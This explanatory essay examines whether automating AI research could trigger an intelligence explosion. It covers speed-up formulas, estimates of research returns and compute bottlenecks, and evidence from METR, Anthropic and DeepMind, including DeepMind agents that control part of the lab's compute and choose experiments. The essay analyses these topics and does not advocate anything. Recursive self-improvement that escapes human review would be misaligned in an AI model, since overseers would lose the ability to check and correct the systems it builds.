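Suppose a new design needs twice as much computation as the transformer at 10¹⁸ operations, but its efficiency relative to the transformer grows by a factor of 2.4 with every tenfold increase in computation, as the transformer's did relative to the LSTM. The new design would be slightly ahead at 10¹⁹ operations and almost 100 times as efficient at 10²⁴. A search that tested designs only at 10¹⁸ operations would reject it.

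Automated searches work in this range. ASI-Arch's small models took about 10¹⁷ operations each to train, while Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶. Testing more designs at the small size would find more of the modest gains that hold at every size, but it would not help identify a design that improves faster with scale.

An agent could test each design at several sizes and fit a trend to the results. Gundlach and colleagues found the gap between LSTMs and transformers this way, and their final experiments took three days on eight GPUs. Measuring the slope for one kind of network took about 12 hours, or at most 96 GPU-hours. ASI-Arch spent less than six GPU-hours on each design, so its exploration budget would have covered about 100 slope measurements instead of 1,773 single tests. A laboratory could afford to measure slopes, and newer chips than those used in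 the experiment would lower the price.

Fitted trends can still mislead. Kaplan and colleagues also fitted trends across sizes, and the field followed their advice for two years. The penalty for following it shrinks until about 10²⁰ operations and then grows, so anyone who searched only smaller runs would have concluded that the problem was disappearing. Small differences in slope are also easy to confuse with the effects of poor tuning. Even the difference between 0.089 and 0.093 would be worth almost a factor of two after six tenfold increases in compute.

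Past innovations offer some evidence that AI agents could find better designs without much compute. Vaswani and colleagues trained the original transformer on eight GPUs, and it immediately beat the existing translation systems. Its estimated advantage over the LSTM was already 77 times at 2017 compute levels, large enough to notice without a sensitive test. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, found that developers could have made half of the innovations in a catalogue with no more than eight H100 chips, or with the computation used to train GPT-2. But that figure counts every innovation equally, and a few of them supplied most of the gain.

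Larger budgets make this kind of discovery easier. Forethought gives the example of a world that had not found the transformer by 2026. Even a bad implementation of one might then beat an LSTM by a factor of 100, instead of 1,000 for a good one, and any competent researcher would notice. An agent with access to large training runs would therefore need less judgement to recognise such a design than one limited to small tests.

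### The exponent of matrix multiplication

Neural networks spend most of their computation multiplying matrices, so a faster method might make training cheaper. The ordinary method takes about n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the lowest possible exponent of n is 9/4 (Maier, *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*).

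An exponent describes how the number of operations grows as matrices become arbitrarily large, and it leaves out constant factors. A method that takes K · n^2.25 operations beats the ordinary n^3 method only when K is less than n^0.75. At GPT-2 small's width of 768, K would have to be below about 146. At Kimi K2's width of 7,168, the limit is about 780. The limit rises slowly with model size because Kimi K2 has some 8,000 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small but is only about nine times as wide.

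Before the proof, Weinstein (2026) wrote in *Will fast matrix multiplication ever be practical?* that methods with better exponents still struggled to beat conventional ones in everyday computation. Lowering the exponent further may not change that. Practical speedups have come from fitting the calculation to particular chips. *Optimizing Matrix Multiplication* reports that DeepMind's AlphaTensor achieved speedups of 8.5% on one NVIDIA GPU and 10.3% on Google's TPUs after its developers rewarded it for speed on that hardware.

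## How much faster could progress go if the loop were automated?

Automating part of AI research would speed up progress by a limited amount. If AI systems did all of it, progress could keep accelerating, or it could jump to a faster pace and then slow down. The outcome depends on how quickly improvements get harder to find and how far automated researchers can get without more chips. Some published estimates imply that progress would keep accelerating, while others imply that it would slow down.

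### Good's argument

In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses people in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion." Today that phrase usually means AI speeding up AI research so much that years of progress take months.

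Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that this conclusion doesn't follow if each improvement makes the next one harder to find. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, that successor designs one that is 5% better, and the gain keeps halving. Every machine still designs a better one, but none is more than about 21% better than the first. Farming and chip-making have both needed more and more researchers to keep improving at a steady rate.

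AI research differs from farming because better AI systems can supply the extra researchers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) consider AI systems that match expert researchers and cost about as much to run as today's. They estimate that one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, while such companies now employ thousands. Their co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. The group calls the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed, but thinks it suggests an intelligence explosion is possible. Good's argument leaves open whether this workforce would grow faster than the problems get harder.

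### Automating 60% of the work

Good's machine could do every research task, which no current agent can. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and agents can do 60 of those hours' work 10 times faster. The 60 hours shrink to 6, the other 40 stay the same, and the project takes 46 hours, which makes it about 2.2 times faster. In general, if agents do a share f of the work k times faster:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/k)

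| Share automated | Agents 10 times faster | Agents infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 100 |

If agents do 60% of the work, making them infinitely fast would raise the overall speed-up only from 2.2x to 2.5x. Giving them more of the work at their original speed would raise it far more.

These figures assume that every project needs each task in a fixed amount. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives a more general ceiling:

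ceiling = 1 / (1 − f)^(1/(1 − s))

Here s, which lies between zero and one, measures how well extra work on one task makes up for too little on another. For example, a researcher whose agents write code at almost no cost might try ten rough ideas instead of thinking for a week about which one to try. When s is close to zero, extra work hardly helps, and the ceiling for 60% automation is 2.5. At s = 0.5, the ceiling is 6.25.

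With either formula, automating a fixed share of the work speeds up progress once. The pace keeps rising only if the share keeps growing or something else improves. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which automating both software and hardware research fast enough leads to explosive progress, even though some tasks remain hard to automate. But they add that nobody has good data on which tasks those will be or how much they would slow the rest.

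### When AI does all the research

Tom Davidson, Daniel Eth and Thomas Houlden developed Forethought's model of full automation, in which AI systems do all the research and the hardware stays fixed. Its most important quantity is r, the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Cumulative input is all the work done so far, so 200 people working for a year provide twice as much as 100 people do.

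Software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers. If r = 1, each doubling of efficiency takes as much new work as all the earlier work combined. The work needed and the workforce both double each time, so every doubling takes equally long. If r = 2, cumulative work has to grow by a factor of only about 1.4 per doubling, so each doubling takes less time than the last. If r = 0.5, it has to grow by a factor of four, so each doubling takes more time. The table gives the days each doubling takes if the first takes 100.

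| Value of r | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 71 | 50 | 35 | 25 | 281 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 500 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 200 | 400 | 800 | 1,600 | 3,100 |

If r stayed at 2 forever, each doubling would take less time than the last, and an infinite number of them would fit into 341 days. Software can't become infinitely efficient, so r has to fall at some point.

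The table also assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much done. In reality, they duplicate some of one another's work and share the same chips for their experiments. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, allow for this with a second quantity, p:

next doubling time = current doubling time × 2^(p(1/r − 1))

The table uses p = 1, but their central estimate is 0.3. With p = 0.3, r = 2 shortens each doubling by 10% instead of 29%, and r = 0.5 lengthens it by 23% instead of 100%. Doublings still get shorter when r is above 1 and longer when it is below 1.

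Davidson and Houlden's central estimate of r is 1.2, so each doubling would take only about 3% less time than the one before. Most of the speed-up would come at the start. They imagine replacing every human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much labour. In a simple version of their model, progress speeds up only 15-fold, because the systems duplicate work and share chips. After comparing that figure with surveys of AI researchers and other estimates, they settle on a range of 2 to 32, centred on 8.

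They also assume that r falls steadily as software approaches the best possible efficiency, which they place 6 to 16 tenfold improvements away. If every quantity took its central value, r would drop below 1 after about seven doublings. By then, progress would be only about a sixth faster than just after the initial jump.

Davidson and Houlden ran many simulations with values drawn from these ranges. In about 60% of them, software improvements alone produced at least three years' worth of recent AI progress in one year, and in about 20% they produced at least ten years' worth. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in the specific numbers.

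### Where the estimate of r comes from

Davidson and Houlden started with Epoch AI's analysis of computer vision, which they consider the best data available. In that field, training efficiency doubled about 1.4 times for every doubling of the number of researchers. They then made several adjustments.

| Step | Value of r after it |
|---|---|
| Training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes models more capable | 2.8 |
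| Methods used after pretraining also improve | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers get no larger machines to explore | 1.7 |
| Improvements get harder to find by 2030 | 1.2 |

Several of these steps are guesses. The first adjustment multiplies r by 2, a compromise between 1.7 from small machine-learning experiments and 2.5 from studies of human productivity. With the other steps unchanged, using 1.7 gives a final r of about 1.0, and using 2.5 gives about 1.5. So the choice between those two sources could determine whether progress accelerates.

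Chan and colleagues rely on estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who found central values of r from 1.2 to 1.9 in three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed that high and nothing else limited progress, AI would advance ten times as fast as today within about 18 months.

Cunningham and colleagues get a lower figure by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of total research input. They assume that both have tripled each year, so r is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1. But with Ho's best guess for efficiency growth, tenfold a year, the same calculation gives 2.1, and the 80% interval around that guess gives values from 0.6 to 3.6.

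Past gains are also an uncertain guide because some of them, like the transformer's, grew with the training budget. That part of the apparent return to research was really a return to larger machines, which a loop with fixed hardware wouldn't get. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 10, improving A from 2 to 10 raises capability from 20 to 100, but any further improvement in A has no effect until T grows. Another, more optimistic explanation is that researchers may have found methods that suit growing budgets because their budgets were growing, and might have found different ones if computing power had stayed fixed.

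Progress could start to accelerate before AI does all the research. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points. If each point makes research 15% more productive, those 0.065 points raise research effort by about 1%, which produces another 1% gain in efficiency when r = 1. If each point raises productivity by more than 15%, the loop speeds up without outside help.

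Productivity is currently estimated to rise by at most about 9% for each point on the index. This is based on a fourfold gain over a 16-point rise in the index. Anthropic's staff reported the fourfold gain, and it is probably too high. The conclusion depends heavily on r. If r were 2.1 instead of 1, the threshold would fall to about 7%, and 9% would be enough to meet it.

### Would the loop run out of compute?

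Millions of AI researchers would still have to share the laboratory's chips for their experiments. How much this would slow them down depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use a standard formula from economics:

F = (γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ)L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

F is research effort, K is the compute available for experiments, L is research labour, and γ sets the relative importance of compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily a laboratory can substitute labour for compute, or the reverse. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute, but if it is below 1, a fixed supply of compute limits research effort however much labour is added.

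At σ = 0.5 and γ = 0.5, the formula becomes F = 1 / (0.5/K + 0.5/L). With one unit each of compute and labour, F is 1. Ten units of labour raise it to 1.8, and unlimited labour raises it to 2, just as if agents had automated half the work and left the other half alone. Davidson's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) gives the ceilings for other values of σ, again treating labour and compute as equally important.

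| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed with today's compute |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 times today's |
| 0.67 | 4 |
| 0.71 | 6 |
| 0.83 | 32 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 |
| 1 or more | No ceiling |

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett doubt that a software-only acceleration would last beyond a single tenfold improvement. Epoch AI has supported this view with an estimate from American manufacturing, where the elasticity of substitution between labour and machinery, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is about 0.7. If AI research were similar, even an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers could make progress only about six times as fast.

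Davidson and Houlden set the elasticity at 1 in their model, so they left out any hard ceiling. Whitfill and Wu show that if the elasticity is below 1, an explosion requires each software improvement to make further improvements so much easier that progress would explode even with a fixed human staff. They consider that implausible.

### Opposite answers from one set of data

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They examined how compute per employee changed as compute became much cheaper relative to wages. Their first estimate was 2.58. At that value, if wages double relative to the price of compute, a laboratory uses about six times as much compute per employee. Labour and compute would then be easy to substitute for each other, and there would be no ceiling.

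Larger models may need larger experiments, so they repeated the calculation, replacing a laboratory's total compute with the number of experiments it could run near the size of the largest models. This time the estimate was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

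The two results conflict because the price of compute fell while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Over the same period, laboratories spent a growing share of their money on computing. If the price of compute is the right measure, they were probably using compute in place of researchers, but if the price of an experiment is the right one, researchers probably couldn't easily take the place of experiments.

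The data can't show which version is right. They consist of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and the headcounts include staff who do no research. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every laboratory always used a third as much for research as for training. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments, which makes the second estimate especially fragile. Epoch AI has since estimated that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside the final training runs. The wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. In a paper with Cunningham and other colleagues, Whitfill and Wu themselves call these findings inconclusive.

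### Getting more from the same chips

Davidson doubts that estimates from manufacturing apply to AI research. They typically come from cases where the ratio of labour to machinery varied by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. They also measure the effect of more workers, not smarter or faster ones. A sixfold limit on the speed-up also seems implausibly low to Davidson, because unlimited expert labour could get more from the same chips by designing better experiments, stopping failing runs early and testing ideas on smaller models.

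More efficient software would also let a laboratory run more experiments. If a new method halves the computation needed for training, the same chips can train twice as many models of a given quality and run twice as many AI researchers. In Whitfill and Wu's formula, doubling both compute and labour doubles research effort, whatever the elasticity.

Sceptics reply that experiments have to keep up with the best models. Suppose a laboratory can run one full-size experiment for each frontier model it trains. A method that doubles training efficiency helps the experiment and the frontier model equally, so if the laboratory uses the saving to build a better model, it can still run only one experiment at that model's level. To run more, it would have to learn more from small models.

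In reply, Davidson points out that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even as the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell. That number fell because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of compute. This is a good argument against the strictest version of the bottleneck claim. But if much of the improvement came from methods that work better at larger scale, it depended on growing budgets and is weak evidence of what would happen if they stopped growing.

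Muon's history supports both sides. Its inventors found it using training runs that lasted minutes, but the problem with attention scores appeared only in a model with 53 billion parameters. A million AI researchers could have done the early stage with very little compute, but they would still have had to wait for the larger test.

In 2025, Davidson estimated a 10% to 40% chance that software alone would increase effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year, despite compute bottlenecks. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* criticises the whole approach because its formula describes research effort at one moment, while the dispute is about a loop that changes over time. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill say that experts disagree wildly, and they want evidence from tests designed for this question.

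### Training runs, chips and data

Adding researchers can't shorten a training run that is already under way. Chan and colleagues note that training runs can take three months or more. At that length, a laboratory that needs each model to design the next would get at most four generations a year.

A laboratory could use some of its efficiency gains to shorten training runs. If a new method makes training three times as efficient, the laboratory can train an equally good model in one month instead of three, but that uses up the whole gain and leaves none for a better model. Davidson and Houlden added this trade-off to their simulations, and it changed the chance of fitting three years of progress into one by only about a percentage point. Laboratories can also give a finished model further training or change the software around it. Both take less time than training a new model, but nobody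 knows how much improvement they can produce.

Chips are slower to improve because building factories and data centres takes years. Better AI can bring in more revenue to pay for them, but that loop also depends on power supplies, investors and local politics. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Still, chip supply is growing rapidly, so models that hold hardware fixed leave out progress that would probably happen anyway.

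Data could run short too. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and coding, models can learn from their own attempts because a program can check the answers, but in biology, checking an answer may require a laboratory experiment that takes months.

### Goals that are hard to score

An automated loop needs a way to decide which changes are improvements. Eryk Salvaggio (2026) builds a critique on this point in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asking what the "self" refers to. In Salvaggio's view, a loop improves whatever its automatic signal measures, and something outside the loop has to change that signal when it stops being useful.

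Salvaggio accepts that models have become much better at coding and mathematics, and attributes much of this to reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. But that doesn't mean they have gained the other abilities research requires. Salvaggio compares a closed loop of AI systems to a microphone in front of its own speaker, which turns any sound into noise. A loop needs varied input to keep improving, and agents that share training tend to converge on the same ideas.

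As evidence, Salvaggio cites a study from the summer of 2026. Researchers gave agents the questions from papers that people had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but not yet published. The papers' authors then graded the agents' work. The agents could set up the code for experiments, but they made poor use of feedback and carried on with approaches that had clearly failed.

The comparison with a microphone fits a model trained on its own writing better than it fits an architecture search. ASI-Arch trained 1,773 small networks and got results that its language models couldn't have produced by themselves. But other experiments support the concern about variety. Most of the models in Prime Intellect's speedrun experiments tried the same winning ideas, and Yoshimura and colleagues found that a language model kept returning to familiar architectures.

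The study tested work that could limit how much partial automation speeds up research. If choosing questions and recognising failed approaches takes up 10% of research time, and agents can't do it, then no improvement in the other 90% will make research more than ten times faster. Salvaggio expects proponents to reply that the study tested only existing models, which is fair, because agents have improved quickly at other research tasks.

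Cunningham and colleagues think a self-sustaining acceleration is possible, but they take a similar concern seriously. They distinguish narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. If only the narrow ones are easy to check, they could accelerate without the broad ones.

Even within AI research, Cunningham and colleagues expect uneven gains and temporary spurts of growth. Suppose training a model takes 50 hours of one kind of computation and 50 of another, and agents can improve only the first. If they cut the first to 5 hours, training becomes about 1.8 times as fast, but eliminating it would make training only twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work that takes few resources to check, such as making finished models run faster, and less with designing architectures.

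## How far have the leading laboratories automated the loop, and with what effect?

AI writes most of the code at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and DeepMind's agents run some of their own experiments for the next Gemini model. People still guide most of this work and probably make the most expensive decisions. METR estimates that Anthropic's models now improve about twice as fast as they used to, mostly because of AI. The published evidence can't show how much of that speedup came from better architectures.

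### Who writes the code

Writing code is the most automated step of the design loop. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the amount of code each engineer produced stayed roughly constant from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024.

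The technology site Tom's Hardware gives more of Anthropic's figures. Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged. On the hardest and vaguest coding tasks, it succeeded 76% of the time in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. Anthropic also asks each new model to make a piece of training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic can't have sped up its real training runs by nearly that much, because its engineers had presumably already optimised the code for those runs. The test also suits agents, as kernels suited AlphaEvolve, because a program can time the result immediately.

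The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports similar figures from the safety report for Gemini 4 Argon. AI writes over 75% of DeepMind's production code. The share of changes with around 75% AI involvement rose from 44% in April to 91% in September, but about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

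OpenAI also uses agents internally, and has a system to monitor them.

### Who chooses what to try

At DeepMind, agents now choose some experiments, which goes beyond writing the code for experiments that others have chosen. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who leads the development of Gemini, described the arrangement on the company's podcast in November 2026. According to *Google DeepMind Just Handed AI Agents the Keys to Its Own Compute* (Faisal, 2026), the agents control part of the laboratory's compute, decide which experiments to run with it and carry them out.

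DeepMind has not disclosed how much compute the agents control or what kinds of experiment they run. The description fits both an agent that tries 1,000 learning rates, which simple search programs have done for decades, and one that tries 1,000 new kinds of layer. *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) lists architecture design among the tasks AI now helps with, but that is the article's explanation of the technique, not a quotation from Kavukcuoglu.

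When Anthropic introduced Mythos Preview in April 2026, it said the speed-up from AI was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". METR looked at the question again between August and October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training. Anthropic's researchers did see "signs of life" that suggested this could change soon.

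METR has also tested research judgement directly by asking models to design new AI evaluations, which its own researchers then scored. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the researchers considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply to such judgement than to coding, because it may take months to find out whether a choice of research direction was right.

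| Step of the design loop | Who does it in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Propose | Mostly people, although DeepMind's agents choose some experiments |
| Implement | AI writes most of the code, usually with human guidance |
| Train small models | Agents run some of the experiments at DeepMind |
| Evaluate | Agents can read results, but models design poor evaluations |
| Select | Unclear, because DeepMind has not said how often people review its agents' decisions |
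| Scale up | Probably people, given the cost of a full-size run |

### What would count as a closed loop

Kavukcuoglu made two statements about recursive self-improvement within days of each other that seem to conflict because he used the term in different senses. On the podcast, he said full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that keep improving themselves in a continuing loop, was still far away. In an interview with the *Financial Times* published on 29 November, he used the term for AI that helps people build its successors, and called it a major factor in DeepMind's recent progress, which included four Gemini 4 models in five weeks.

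*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey by Wen and co-authors, defines improvement as recursive when a gain in the system makes it better at producing later gains. Repeating an optimisation many times isn't enough. DARTS could run from start to finish without a person, but finding a better image network did nothing to improve DARTS itself. At the leading laboratories, each new model is probably a better research assistant than the last, but people still take part in most steps. A closed loop would have to run without people and use each gain to help produce the next.

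An experiment could test for the second one. Suppose an old model and its successor each get the same training recipe, the same chips and a month to improve the recipe. If the old model makes it 10% more efficient and the successor makes it 15% more efficient, the successor is better at this research. Both have to start from the same recipe because if the successor started from the old model's improved version, it might find only 5% because the easy improvements were gone.

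The survey concludes that systems can keep useful changes and, in limited settings, get better at making further ones. The studies it covers don't establish that self-improvement accelerates reliably. None was done with access to a leading laboratory's internal records of the kind METR saw.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

A METR team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. The team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic let METR use its models free of charge for the work but did not pay it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models.

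The main published evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's best models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval covers only the statistical uncertainty within one analysis. Other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two explanations for this lower figure. Anthropic's earlier scores may understate how fast it was already improving. If the old pace in the example was really 13.6 points a year, 19 points would be an acceleration of only 1.4. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do, in which case comparing its scores with theirs hides some of its progress.

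METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate on well-specified tasks, though it would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If that means 80% of the extra speed, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate instead of 1.9. METR thought other causes had probably contributed in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

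The 80% figure matters most for automation, but outsiders can't check it. Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had more than one plausible interpretation, so full publication might not have settled the matter.

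There were smaller problems too. Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR also acknowledged that it had an incentive not to criticise the redactions, because it could lose future access by doing so.

### What the index can't show about architecture

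A benchmark index measures a finished model, so it does not show where an improvement came from. If one model gains five points because its designers found a better kind of attention, and another gains five because its developers wrote better practice problems for reinforcement learning, the index rises by the same amount. METR's public report does not divide the acceleration among the stages of training, and the redactions covered its estimates of algorithmic progress, which would have come closest to showing the source of the gains.

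The index also leaves out much of what architects do. Most of the changes to open models since 2017 have made them cheaper to run on long texts. These changes raise benchmark scores only if the developer spends the savings on a larger model or more training. Agents could therefore make an important architectural advance, such as halving the cost of attention, without raising their laboratory's score.

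Older evidence suggests that architecture accounts for a small part of the gain. In Patel and Han's experiments, newer data saved far more computation than newer training recipes. Those experiments covered small models and left out reinforcement learning, so they are weak evidence about Claude in 2026. But if agents now generate training problems, filter text and fix bugs as well as designing layers, the overall pace could have doubled without architecture research speeding up.

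A better test would train small models with each successive version of Anthropic's recipe, holding data and compute fixed. The company probably has these results already, since it needs them to choose its next design. It could publish the rate of improvement without revealing the designs.

### From eight times the code to twice the research

Anthropic itself calls the eightfold rise in code almost certainly an overstatement of the gain in productivity. In July 2026 Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated what the figure might mean for research. The model divides a researcher's work into coding and everything else:

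research output = √(code × other work)

The square root reflects an assumption that researchers spent about half their time coding before AI. If the amount of code rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, research output rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8.

Other formulas in the same family give nearly the same answer, whether code is a good or a poor substitute for other work, because people choose how to spend their time. If extra code had been nearly useless without more thinking, researchers would have spent the time they saved on thinking, and code would not have risen eightfold. In the extreme case, where every project needs code and thinking in fixed proportions, a researcher who spent no time coding could do at most twice as much thinking, and so could use only twice as much code.

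This reasoning fails if much of the code has little value. AI tends to write longer code, and people ask it for tools and tests they would never have written by hand. In a METR experiment from early 2025, developers wrote 1.2 to 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. Dividing by a middle value of 1.83 reduces the eightfold increase in code to 4.4 times, and the gain in research to 2.1 times. One of Kwa's colleagues thought the real increase in code might be closer to 2.5 times, which gives a research gain of 1.6 times. Kwa's central estimate was about 2.5.

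Faster researchers still have to wait for experiments. Kwa cites Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb that the pace of research depends on researchers' speed to the power 0.55, while compute accounts for the rest. By that rule, researchers who work 2.8 times as fast make research about 1.8 times as fast, so most of the eightfold gain in code is lost before it can improve the models.

### How much faster are Anthropic's researchers?

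Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, worked backwards from METR's result. Models improve through more compute and better methods, so if the growth of compute has not sped up, improvement in methods must have sped up by more than overall progress has. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report.

Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve tenfold, which is Ho's best guess when data and later training are included. If overall progress becomes a times as fast with no change in the growth of compute, then:

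speed-up in methods = a + (a − 1) × ln 5 / ln 10

Cotra assumes that finding better methods depends equally on researchers and on compute for experiments, so finding them n times as fast requires researchers to work n² times as fast. The table applies this rule to four of METR's estimates.

| Speed-up in AECI scores | Speed-up in methods | Speed-up of researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 (lowest of METR's alternatives) | 1.2 | 1.4 |
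| 1.4 (all developers included) | 1.7 | 2.8 |
| 1.9 (main estimate) | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 2.9 (highest of the alternatives) | 4.2 | 18 |

A small change in the first column makes a large difference in the last. With all developers included, the required speed-up is 2.8, the same as Kwa's figure before any discount for wordy code. Under METR's main estimate, it is more than twice that. Kwa's figure and METR's main estimate could both be right, because Kwa used data from the spring, counted only help with coding and assumed that AI did not help with the other half of the work. But if AI had helped little outside coding by October, the lower estimate of acceleration would fit the code figures better.

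Cotra's own figure is higher, at around ten times. When progress speeds up, researchers also use up the easy improvements faster, so they need ever more help to maintain the new pace. Cotra calls the figure very uncertain but notes that it is close to the speed-up of about 12 times that Anthropic's staff have informally reported.

Staff reports are weak evidence of how much AI speeds up work. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey on automation and found the sample too small and the questions too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explained that for a fourfold speed-up, AI would have to be as useful as having every employee do everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking, and judged this very unlikely. People can also be wrong about the direction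 of the effect. In METR's 2025 experiment, developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Their tools were much weaker than today's, so the size of that error may no longer apply, but the experiment is a good reason to prefer measurements to impressions.

### A steeper line or a single jump?

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see one jump, at Mythos, and an otherwise unchanged rate of progress. A single jump can look like an acceleration. If scores normally rise by one point a month and one unusually good model adds eight points at once, scores rise by 20 points that year instead of 12, which looks like a 1.7-fold acceleration, but they rise by only 12 the year after.

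Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule this out, because their scores kept rising at the faster rate after Mythos. The estimate was about 1.7 before the newest models were added. This is a good reply if all the models are dated by when Anthropic first had them. If the older models are dated by public release instead, the last few points would appear too early on the graph and make the line look steeper than it should.

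Anthropic's own estimates had been moving in the same direction. Benzinga (2026) reported in August that the company considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. The private version was less definite. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that its central estimate was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. The difference mattered because a doubling is a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. These figures and METR's later estimate all rest on Anthropic's data, so they are not independent, but the figures make it less likely that METR's result depends on one odd choice of benchmark. Greenblatt, by contrast, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

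Revenue is hard to interpret as an outside check on the laboratories. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. Most of that pattern can arise even if no company's growth rate rises. If one company earns $10 billion and triples its revenue every year, and another earns $1 billion and grows tenfold, their combined revenue grows 3.6-fold in the first year and 4.8-fold in the second. Over the period Todd studied, OpenAI was growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold.

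### What might happen next

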